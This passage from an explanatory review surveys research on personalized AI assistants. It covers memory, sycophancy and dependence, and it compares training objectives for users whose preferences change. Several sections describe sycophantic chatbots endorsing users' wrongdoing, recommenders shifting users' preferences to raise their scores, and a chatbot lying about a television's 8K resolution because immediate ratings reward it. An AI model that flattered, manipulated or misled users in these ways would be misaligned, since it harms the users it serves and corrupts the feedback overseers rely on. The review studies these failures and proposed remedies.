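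Memory itself can't have caused the lower willingness to take advice, because the memory group's assistant had nothing to remember in the first session. But it already had the same instructions on how to personalize as the survey group's assistant, and Akbulut and colleagues think these instructions may explain the difference. Jain and colleagues suspected a similar cause when memory profiles made models more sycophantic.

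Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice. Comfort with asking humans fell in the control and memory groups, but not in the survey group. Relative to comfort with the chatbot, comfort with experts ended 0.29 SD higher in the survey group than in the control group, which was significant after correction. The difference for friends was 0.25 SD and not quite significant.

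Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant working from a survey seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser. They didn't test this explanation. They also replaced the separate analyses they had preregistered for this outcome with a single combined one. Every group used an assistant, so the trial can't show that the assistant caused the fall. Thinking about difficult relationships for five days might itself have made participants warier of asking friends for advice.

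In a smaller study, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional-support companion with memory for two weeks, and its helpfulness ratings rose over time. A control group helps show whether memory caused such a rise, because in the DeepMind trial perceived usefulness also rose when the assistant remembered nothing.

### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

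Hannah Kirk, who led PRISM-X, also led a longer trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, to make the chatbot more or less inclined to befriend the user. They also randomized whether the chatbot received summaries of past chats and whether people discussed emotional matters or government policy.

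Participants noticed the chatbot's memory. When asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. It made them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale, and made AI in general seem more conscious, by 4.5 points. Relationship-seeking behavior moved the friend rating more, by 14.5 points.

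People rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Developers who collect ratings after one conversation would overestimate how much people will like this behavior a month later. Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew. People with relationship-seeking chatbots felt sadder when the week's conversations ended, and at the end of the trial they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. They gained no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health.

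Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to dependence, in which people keep wanting something that they enjoy less and less. They classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. One person's ratings over four weeks are noisy, so some people would fall into this category by chance. The difference between randomized groups is more informative. It implies about one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so they may have been reacting to the end of the study.

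Another four-week trial shows how hard it is to interpret heavy use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomized the topics and whether people typed or spoke, but not personalization. People who used it longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on chatbots and less social at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness during the month may have led some to use it more. Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so either change could have been seasonal.

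### Do people follow the advice, and does it help?

Many people say they act on the advice an assistant gives them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. The hobby group's figure suggests that some of the advice people counted was easy to take. Even so, people reported following more than 60 percent of the advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes.

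For a random half of the advice group, the chatbot could see the person's demographics and survey answers. This raised reported advice-following from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, and these people also reported higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose chatbot lacked the information. The result favors personalization and seems to contradict the lower willingness to take advice in the DeepMind trial, but the two trials used different measures. Akbulut and colleagues asked about advice immediately after each session, while Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later what people had done.

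Getting advice briefly lowered well-being compared with talking about hobbies, and made no difference in the longer run. These results don't support the idea that people follow the advice because it makes them better off. However, one conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being, and a person can benefit from good career advice without feeling happier two weeks later.

### Advice that takes the user's side

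The clearest evidence that people can prefer an assistant that may serve them worse comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans on what happens when an AI approves of the user's side in a conflict.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in a Reddit dispute whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of that person's behavior or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the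 opposite.

The table shows the results of the live conversations. Trust is on a scale from 0 to 7, and the other measures are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Approving minus disapproving chatbot | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
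| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Intention to use it again for similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

Willingness to repair combined apologizing, acting to improve the situation, and changing one's own behavior. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where approval lowered this willingness by 1.34 and 1.04 points. Participants in those experiments also wrote a message to the other person, and they apologized or admitted fault in 75 percent of messages after a disapproving reply and 50 percent after an approving one. Telling people that the reply came from a human instead of an AI didn't significantly change the effect on their judgment.

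A company that trained on these ratings, or on return visits, would choose the approving chatbot. It is harder to establish whether that chatbot served people worse. Outsiders had judged the person to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged who was right in the live conversations, where the researchers assigned approval or disapproval at random. The approving chatbot may have talked some people out of apologies they didn't owe, and the disapproving chatbot may have made some blameless people feel guilty.

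The comparison also can't separate the effects of approval and disapproval, because Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral chatbot. They found that people often took neutral answers as mild approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral version by using a second model call to remove affirming language from a chatbot's answers. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral version did. The two studies measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that criticism may account for part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

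In their main trial, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group had a weaker preference than the neutral group for asking close friends and family for advice over asking the chatbot, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD). There was no significant effect on the other three primary outcomes, which were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself.

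The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social life, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 SD). The researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. People in the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so how they felt about that time changed more than their behavior. The researchers' explanation is that people compare their friends with a chatbot that understands them effortlessly. But this comparison is between two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

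In a further experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other styles to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, so they weren't simply mistaking agreement for good advice. Many may have wanted sympathy, which is reasonable in a conversation, but that preference may be a poor basis for training an adviser.

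### Separating the causes

Of the three candidates, personalization has the weakest demonstrated effects on people. It made them slightly more inclined to see the assistant as a friend, probably led them to share more personal details, and made them a little more likely to report following advice. People felt closer to the assistant with repeated use, whether or not it was personalized. Agreeableness changed people's judgments after one conversation. In the three-week trial, it can't have worked through memory, because the chatbots retained nothing between sessions.

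These causes may still work together. Earlier experiments found that memory profiles can make some models more sycophantic, so memory could affect people by making an assistant more agreeable. The two trials that randomized memory weren't designed to test this. The steering vector Kirk and colleagues used also made the model much more sycophantic as it became more relationship-seeking, so their trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement. People can even mistake warmth for memory, since those whose chatbot remembered nothing rated it 13 points more personalized when it was relationship-seeking.

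A trial could separate the effects of agreeableness and memory by giving each person one of four assistants: agreeable or balanced, each with or without memory. If memory did more harm with the agreeable assistants than with the balanced ones, that would be evidence that memory and agreeableness reinforce each other. A fifth group with no assistant would show how much people change anyway. The trial would need to use current assistants, because in the trials above, the assistant was GPT-4o or an older Llama model whenever the model was named.

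### What a trial would need to detect drift

None of these trials measured drift. Lower satisfaction with friends might be a sign of drift or a sound judgment about those friends.

A trial has to run long enough for the assistant's novelty to wear off and for the assistant to gather enough history to adapt to. With 330 people per group, about as many as in the DeepMind trial, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD. If a personalized assistant shifted some outcome by 0.01 SD a week compared with an unpersonalized one, the difference would take 22 weeks to get that large. With 1,000 people per group, the detectable difference is 0.125 SD, which would take about 13 weeks to reach. After five days, the difference would be less than 0.01 SD, far too small for either trial to detect.

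A trial of six months to a year, with monthly measurements, could also show whether an effect keeps growing or levels off. Surveying participants again some time after they stop using the assistant could show whether the effect lasts. Such follow-ups are rare. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 trials of AI emotional support, most of which reported no follow-up beyond eight weeks. The meta-analysis found short-term relief of depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect.

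The trial would have to measure whether people endorse the assistant's advice, as well as their mood and satisfaction. Before it began, Alice could write down her goals and the kinds of influence she would accept from an assistant. The researchers would save samples of its advice throughout the trial. At the end, they would tell her how the assistant worked and what had come of the advice, then show her early and late samples in random order, without dates. If people endorsed the late advice less than the early advice, and the drop was larger when the assistant had memory than when it didn't, that would be direct evidence of drift from personalization.

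The trial would also need evidence that doesn't depend on her current opinion, in case the assistant had won her over completely. This could include progress on the goals she wrote down at the start, reports from friends, and whether she made the apology she had been considering.

Few participants' preferences had changed in PRISM-X, so researchers would learn more about lock-in from people whose wants are likely to change during the trial, such as new parents or patients starting rehabilitation.

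## Which version of the user should the system serve?

In a trial like that, Alice's answers could conflict. She might write in January that she wants a strict diet, then say in December that she is glad the assistant talked her out of it. The researchers would have to decide which answer counts for more. The assistant's designers make the same decision earlier, perhaps without noticing, because any objective they train it on favors some version of Alice. That version may be the Alice who made the original request, the one who is hungry tonight, the one who will look back in December, or an idealized Alice who knows all the relevant facts and has had time to think.

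### Eight objectives and two test cases

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose user can change. Most of them add up scores over a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t)$$

The possible objectives differ in which cognitive state $\theta$ they use to compute the scores: the user's state at each step ($\theta_t$), at the start ($\theta_0$), or at the end ($\theta_H$), or a state that the designer picks ($\theta^*$).

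One test case is Bob, the skeptic whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. In another, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

The table shows the best policy under each objective. Where several policies tie, Carroll and colleagues list the least desirable one.

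| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob, starting as a skeptic | Derek, starting with his ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| One-step reward | The present user, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Convert him | Push him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
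| Reward under natural change | The user as he would have been without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Influence forbidden | The user at each step, with no influence allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| Improvement for every self | Every self the user could become | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

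Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, has the same scores as Bob, so she stays on her couch under the two rules that always leave both men alone.

A system that optimizes real-time reward converts Bob because he will give higher scores later, as a believer. One-step reward removes that incentive, but it also ignores delayed harms, such as users losing trust in a feed that shows misleading headlines.

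The argument for final reward is that people judge better in hindsight. But final reward gives a system even more freedom to change people, because the skeptical Bob's scores never count if he ends up a believer. Under real-time reward, converting him becomes worthwhile only from the third step. Under final reward it is worthwhile after one step, because as a believer he scores the push at 100, whereas if the system does nothing he stays a skeptic and scores that at 10. Derek's assistant would keep him writing until the last step and then stop, presumably so that he is ambitious again when he scores all the poetry.

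Raters judge a language model's answer after reading all of it, so training on their ratings resembles final reward if each word counts as a step. If each answer counts as a step, it resembles one-step reward. Either way, flattery that pleases the rater raises the score.

### Holding the system to the first request

Initial reward seems to avoid these problems. If the user's later preferences never count, the system gains nothing by making them easier to satisfy.

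Carroll and colleagues have Derek, as an unhappy poet, score each step at −10. Suppose each step is a month, and the ambitious Derek would give 10 to each month of writing and 0 to any other month. An assistant that serves the ambitious Derek gets him writing and keeps encouraging him however unhappy he is, because the unhappy Derek's scores don't count. After a year of writing, the total is 120 by the ambitious Derek's scores and −120 by the unhappy Derek's. After ten years, the totals are 1,200 and −1,200.

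The assistant has also changed Derek's preferences, which using his initial reward was supposed to discourage. The life he wanted when he was ambitious happened to be one that would change what he wanted, so judging the assistant by his original preferences didn't keep them from changing.

One could defend the assistant, because a miserable first year doesn't prove that Derek made a mistake. People do sacrifice happiness for ambitions, and he knew that poetry might not make him happy. But a plan that nothing he says later can alter is harder to defend.

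Optimizing for initial reward can also cause lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the policy that scores best is to keep showing them to him. If he later becomes a skeptic by chance, the system will try to convert him back, regardless of what he now wants.

Carroll and colleagues give a more everyday example based on the cooking game Overcooked. A robot and a person make soup by putting onions into pots and carrying plates of soup to the counter. The person comes to prefer whichever job they do, and each onion they deliver moves their preference halfway toward onions. Every soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a person who enjoys delivering onions can score more. A robot that maximizes real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until a person who prefers plates switches to onions. A robot that maximizes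 initial reward has an incentive to keep that person from ever delivering an onion, even when delivering one would help them both.

A possible compromise is to score each step by the preferences the user would probably have had by then without the system:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose Alice, left to herself, has a 70 percent chance of still wanting a strict diet in June and a 30 percent chance of having relaxed. In June, the assistant weights the strict Alice's scores by 0.7 and the relaxed Alice's by 0.3. This allows for changes that would have happened anyway. But Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so his assistant still pushes him. Under this objective, the assistant also doesn't aim to help people improve beyond what they would have managed alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

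### Rules so safe that they permit only inaction

A stricter rule lets the system maximize real-time reward only with policies that don't influence the user. Under this rule, Diana's trainer can't nudge her, because a nudge gives her energy and so changes her.

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that allows influence if every self gains from it. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that a user in state $\theta$ would expect to give policy $\pi$. A policy is permitted if

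$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The system picks a permitted policy that it can't improve for any self without making another worse off. Carroll and colleagues call this objective ParetoUD. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

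Such agreement may be rare. Doing nothing always passes, because it is the baseline that policies are compared with, but any other policy fails if even one self objects, such as the skeptical Bob, the unhappy poet or the tired Diana.

Every self that the system could bring about also has a veto. If an assistant could soothe Alice until she stopped caring about her health, that version of her could veto the salads even if the assistant never soothed her. A more persuasive system could create more selves, and each additional self can only shrink the set of permitted policies. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Inaction has drawbacks too, since it leaves Alice with the habits that made her ask for help.

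The remaining objective, privileged reward, serves one self chosen by the designer. It can give good results if the designer chooses well, for example by favoring the skeptical Bob and the energetic Diana, but the scores don't identify which self is the right one.

The system could serve an idealized version of the user, such as Railton's fully informed self, but designers would first have to settle disputes about what counts as rational. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) discusses someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could be nudged into paying £200. This person cares much less about their retired self than about their present one. Their idealized self would welcome the nudge if that is a reasoning error and object if it is a reasonable preference, and experts disagree about which it is.

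### Preferences about being changed

One way to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's is to ask what each of them thinks about being changed. Diana might have told her trainer to push her when she was tired, while Bob never asked anyone to make him a believer.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender can't distinguish welcome changes from manipulation without knowing users' meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. They criticize methods that penalize a recommender for shifting its users' preferences "unnaturally", because some users welcome the shift.

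On their account, a system would need to know whether Alice likes the fact that she enjoys burgers, whether she wants to go on enjoying them, and which ways of changing her taste she would accept. The first two can differ because people can have a guilty pleasure that they don't want to lose. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A feed that learned to hide mushroom recipes from this person would fit their taste but frustrate their wish to change it.

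Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something that will change the user. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. Some evidence suggests that people care how they are influenced. *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a study of attempts to change people's behavior, found that participants considered transparent methods more acceptable than opaque ones. But a method's expected effectiveness predicted its acceptability at least as strongly as its transparency did.

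Consent of this kind requires a system to predict how a recommendation will change someone. The effects of whole feeds over several weeks have been hard to detect in field experiments, so a useful warning about one video seems unlikely any time soon. The change may also come from hundreds of videos, none of which would deserve a warning on its own.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could change the user's meta-preferences first and then change the user's preferences with permission. For example, if an assistant persuades Alice that she shouldn't want to be so careful about food, it has changed the meta-preference that was supposed to protect her. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a system could shift them.

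### When the changed person is the judge

Kanwal and Tran treat meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do while it pursues the user's well-being. One limit is reflective endorsement:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole history of the user and the system, and $\theta_T$ is the user's preference state at the end. $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the user in that final state is with what happened, compared with an alternative that was readily available. The designer sets the tolerance, $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$.

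However, a system can pass this test by changing the user who judges it. Suppose the test allows dissatisfaction of up to 0.2. An assistant that spends a year urging Alice to eat well leaves her healthier but irritated, with a dissatisfaction of 0.3, so it fails. An assistant that soothes her instead leaves her content, with a dissatisfaction of 0.05, and passes.

Philosophers and economists have had the same argument about nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, such as by listing healthy dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would afterwards judge themselves better off. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later pointed out that this test often seems to fail when the nudge changes people's values.

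To illustrate the problem, Pettigrew describes a person who prefers to remain childless. The government nudges them into adopting, and they come to love the child and are glad they were nudged. The nudge passes the test, even though it served a goal that the nudge itself created.

Having people judge under better conditions solves part of the problem. Pettigrew interprets the test as what people would say if they had unlimited time, all the relevant evidence and no irrational biases. Under those conditions, an Alice who is content only because the assistant told her that burgers are harmless would change her mind, but the adoptive parent would not, because loving the child isn't a mistake.

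Another fix is to require approval both before and after the change, which would rule out the nudge to adopt. Pettigrew thinks this has problems too and draws on his earlier theory, which gives weight to the values of past, present and future selves. Carroll and colleagues consider that theory a significant step forward but note that it is unclear how to choose the weights. Someone who resets the weights at every decision may also keep abandoning earlier plans.

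Kanwal and Tran have other limits that might catch the soothing assistant. The first to consider is inner coherence, which restricts conflict between layers of preference such as short-term wants, goals, identity and values:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

$D_{\text{coh}}$ is high when the layers would lead to different actions. Suppose Alice would choose a burger 90 percent of the time if she followed her cravings, and 10 percent if she followed her values. An assistant can close this gap by reducing her cravings or by eroding her values. Kanwal and Tran want systems to support people's deeper commitments, but the formula scores both changes equally. Frankfurt's unreflective addict would even score better than the one who fights his craving, since only the second is in conflict. Measuring inner coherence therefore makes the soothing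 assistant look better.

Bounded influence does more to answer the objection. It compares the user's expected preference state under the system's policy $\pi$ with the expected state under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t) \leq B, \qquad \Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}$$

Here $d$ measures distance, $B$ is a total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the gap at any one time. If soothing Alice moves her too far from where she would have been under the baseline, the assistant fails, even if she is content.

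The rule limits good influence as strictly as bad. A lasting change keeps using up the budget, so helping someone quit smoking for good would eventually break the rule. With weekly steps and a budget of 5, a constant gap of 0.1 exhausts the budget in 50 weeks. The formula also compares averages, so a feed that was equally likely to push a user far to the left or far to the right could pass with a gap of zero.

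The choice of baseline also matters a lot. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. They accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence.

Their limit on false beliefs, epistemic integrity, requires that errors in the beliefs behind a user's preferences not grow on average. This would rule out false reassurance. It would also rule out misleading Alice with selected truths, because it applies to the accuracy of her beliefs rather than of the assistant's statements.

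Within these limits, an assistant could still modestly change what Alice cares about without misleading her, and she could endorse the change afterwards. Friends often change one another this way, and it may be acceptable from an assistant if she has agreed to that kind of influence. But nobody can yet apply the limits, because Kanwal and Tran don't specify the distance measures, tolerances or baselines, and a system has to infer a user's preferences and beliefs from behavior and language.

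### Leaving room to change

Rules that protect January Alice can also prevent her from becoming someone with good reasons to disagree with her earlier self. This matters because some experiences are what Paul calls transformative. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes her definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having that kind of experience. It is personally transformative if it substantially changes their point of view, for example by revising their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which can be both.

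Such experiences limit what consent can achieve. They change what we care about "in ways that we cannot fully anticipate" (Sebo and Paul, 2021, *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*). Someone who has never had a child can agree to become a parent, but can't know what they are agreeing to. If a system needed the earlier self's informed approval for every change, it could never support the change that comes with parenthood.

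The user's later self may not settle the matter either. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that people might be happy with some life-changing decisions whichever way they chose. An assistant could then steer a user toward or away from having children and pass an endorsement test in both cases, so the test would not limit which life the assistant picked.

Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage from Paul's 2014 book in which she also sees value in finding out what one's choices lead to, even when they bring hardship. On this view, Derek might gain something from some time as an unhappy poet, but he would gain less if an assistant never let that time end.

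Tomašev and colleagues calculate what holding people to their past could cost. In the full version of their model, circumstances keep changing, and the values best suited to them move at speed $v$. Users learn from experience at rate $w$. As before, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, and $\lambda$ is how fast it updates its estimate of the user. For one user under steady change, the long-run lag behind the best values is

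$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

The default settings are $v = 0.002$, $w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The user lags by 0.04 with no pull, 0.08 with a pull of 0.1, and 0.24 with a pull of 0.5. In every case, the assistant's estimate is only 0.02 behind the user. Under the model's assumption that people rely on an assistant that matches them closely, they would use it 99.8 percent of the time at this distance. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because the user and the assistant fit each other well while both fall behind.

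These results come from equations and simulations that assume one set of values is best for each person's circumstances at any time. The same assumption limits the proposed remedy, which is to weaken the pull when a user is far from those values. A real assistant would have to know the best values to do this, so its designers would again have to choose which version of the user to serve. Updating the estimate faster also reduces the lag and doesn't require that knowledge, but it brings back the risk of mistaking a bad week for a lasting change.

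### Paternalism

An assistant that refuses Alice's order tonight because a better-informed Alice wouldn't place it treats her somewhat like a child. Carroll and colleagues raise the same worry about Diana, who may be right that she doesn't want to be bothered.

Pettigrew distinguishes two kinds of paternalism. Means paternalists will steer people toward better ways of reaching goals they already have, while ends paternalists will also steer them toward goals they don't have. If Alice still wants to be healthy and her assistant lists salads first, it is interfering only with her means. If she has thought it over and would rather enjoy her food, an assistant that tries to restore her old goal is interfering with her ends, which is much harder to justify. She might order fast food in either case, so the assistant can't tell from the order alone whether her goal has changed.

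Some people would also rather make their own mistakes than have someone steer them toward a better choice. Pettigrew responds by asking whether they are glad they were nudged, not just whether they are glad about what they chose.

Any system that adapts to a user already favors some versions of that user over others, so developers can't avoid the choice by declining to make it. A feed trained on tonight's clicks favors tonight's Alice. An assistant trained on ratings from the end of a conversation favors whoever she has become by then, and a memory profile that rarely changes favors last year's Alice. If developers don't choose deliberately, the choice will depend on which data were easiest to collect.

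This reply shows that no adaptive system is neutral, but it doesn't justify developers overriding people for their own good. Under a more modest policy, the assistant would follow Alice's present wishes by default and hold her to an earlier request only if she had asked it to. She could cancel that request, but only after waiting a day. This would let her change the rule after talking to her doctor, but not merely because she was tired at nine in the evening. The wait would protect her only if the assistant didn't spend the day talking her into canceling, so the policy would still need to limit the assistant's influence on her.

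## Changing what the system optimizes

Once developers have decided which version of Alice to serve, they still need a score for the system to maximize, computed from data they can collect. Changing the time horizon alone isn't enough, because a short horizon misses delayed harms and a long one can reward the system for changing her. Researchers have therefore tried changing what counts toward the score.

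### Charging a recommender for changing its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a new recommender would change people before anyone uses it. (Micah Carroll later led the work on Bob and Derek.) The method has four steps:

1. The company collects records of the lists that past recommenders showed and the items people picked.
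2. A neural network learns to predict each person's next pick. It first estimates the person's current preferences, and a fixed formula then turns those into the chance of picking each item. Because the formula never changes, the network has to explain changes in behavior as changes in preferences.
3. The network simulates users of the new recommender. It predicts a pick, adds that pick to the user's history, updates the preferences and repeats.
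4. The designers compare the predicted preferences with preferences they consider safe.

Let $r_t(u, \pi)$ be how well the items that people pick at step $t$ under recommender $\pi$ fit the preferences $u$. The distance from the safe preferences is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[r_t(u_t^{\pi}, \pi) - r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}}, \pi)\right].$$

$D$ is large when people pick things that suit their new tastes but would not have suited the safe ones. The paper uses two versions of "safe": the preferences users started with, $u_0$, and those they would have developed with a recommender that shows random items, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. Training then maximizes the total over time of

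$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_t(u_t^{\pi}, \pi) + \nu_1\, r_t(u_0, \pi) + \nu_2\, r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}}, \pi)\right].$$

In the experiments, all three terms have equal weight, which ranks recommenders in the same order as subtracting a third of each distance from engagement. Suppose a feed has made Alice a gossip fan, and she now scores a gossip clip at 5. She would have scored it at −1 at the start and at 0 after a random feed, so its total is 4. A gardening video that she would score at 2 in all three cases totals 6, so the feed shows her that instead.

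Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices are more predictable when they have certain tastes. A recommender can therefore gain by shifting users toward those tastes. The table gives average scores, and the totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by preferences after a random feed | Total |
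|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users were picking things that their earlier selves would, on average, have disliked. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30 percent, which a company might not accept. The high total in the last row is weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalized recommender was optimized for that total.

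These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A company would want to train on the network's predictions instead, to avoid exposing people to a harmful recommender. Trained this way, the penalized long-horizon recommender still scored 15.52. The network ranked it correctly above the unpenalized one, but overestimated the unpenalized one's total as 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

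The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and real preferences probably change in more complicated ways. They also acknowledge that they define "preferences" as whatever explains a person's choices at the moment, so the method doesn't capture long-term goals and can misclassify choices made while tired as a stable taste.

The designers decide what counts as safe, and neither of the two definitions is neutral. Using people's starting preferences as the standard can lock them in. A random feed depends on the company's catalog, so if that is mostly gossip, a "natural" Alice sees mostly gossip. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences people would develop if they could see all the content and had full control over how their preferences changed, but nobody can collect data on such people. They accept that the penalty will discourage some harmless shifts. Even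 without the penalty, a company could use the predictions to decide which recommenders need a closer look before launch.

### Asking after the consequences are visible

A penalty on preference shifts doesn't stop an assistant from misleading someone whose preferences stay the same. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, address this by changing when people give feedback. In ordinary RLHF, people rate advice before they know how it turned out, so they have to guess the outcome, and the assistant's words can influence their guess.

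Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. A purchase is worth 1 if the television meets the requirement and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot falsely says that one model has 8K and the shopper is 90 percent sure the claim is true, the purchase seems worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. After an honest answer, the shopper buys nothing, which is worth 0. Immediate ratings therefore favor the lie. If the shopper instead rates the chatbot after unpacking the television, the lie is worth −1, so the ratings favor the honest answer.

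Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation instead uses a language model to predict what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen next. A rater sees this predicted outcome before choosing the better of two conversations, and the chatbot is trained on those choices. The simulator isn't given the chatbot's claims when it predicts whether the product is suitable, so the chatbot can't improve its score by raising false hopes. This holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, but the chatbot could still be rewarded for recommending a television that the simulator wrongly treats as having 8K.

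Liang and colleagues trained chatbots for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, and used a language model to simulate both the user and the rater. When they trained the shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of users' decisions fell below zero. When they trained it on hindsight ratings instead, both satisfaction and the real value of decisions rose.

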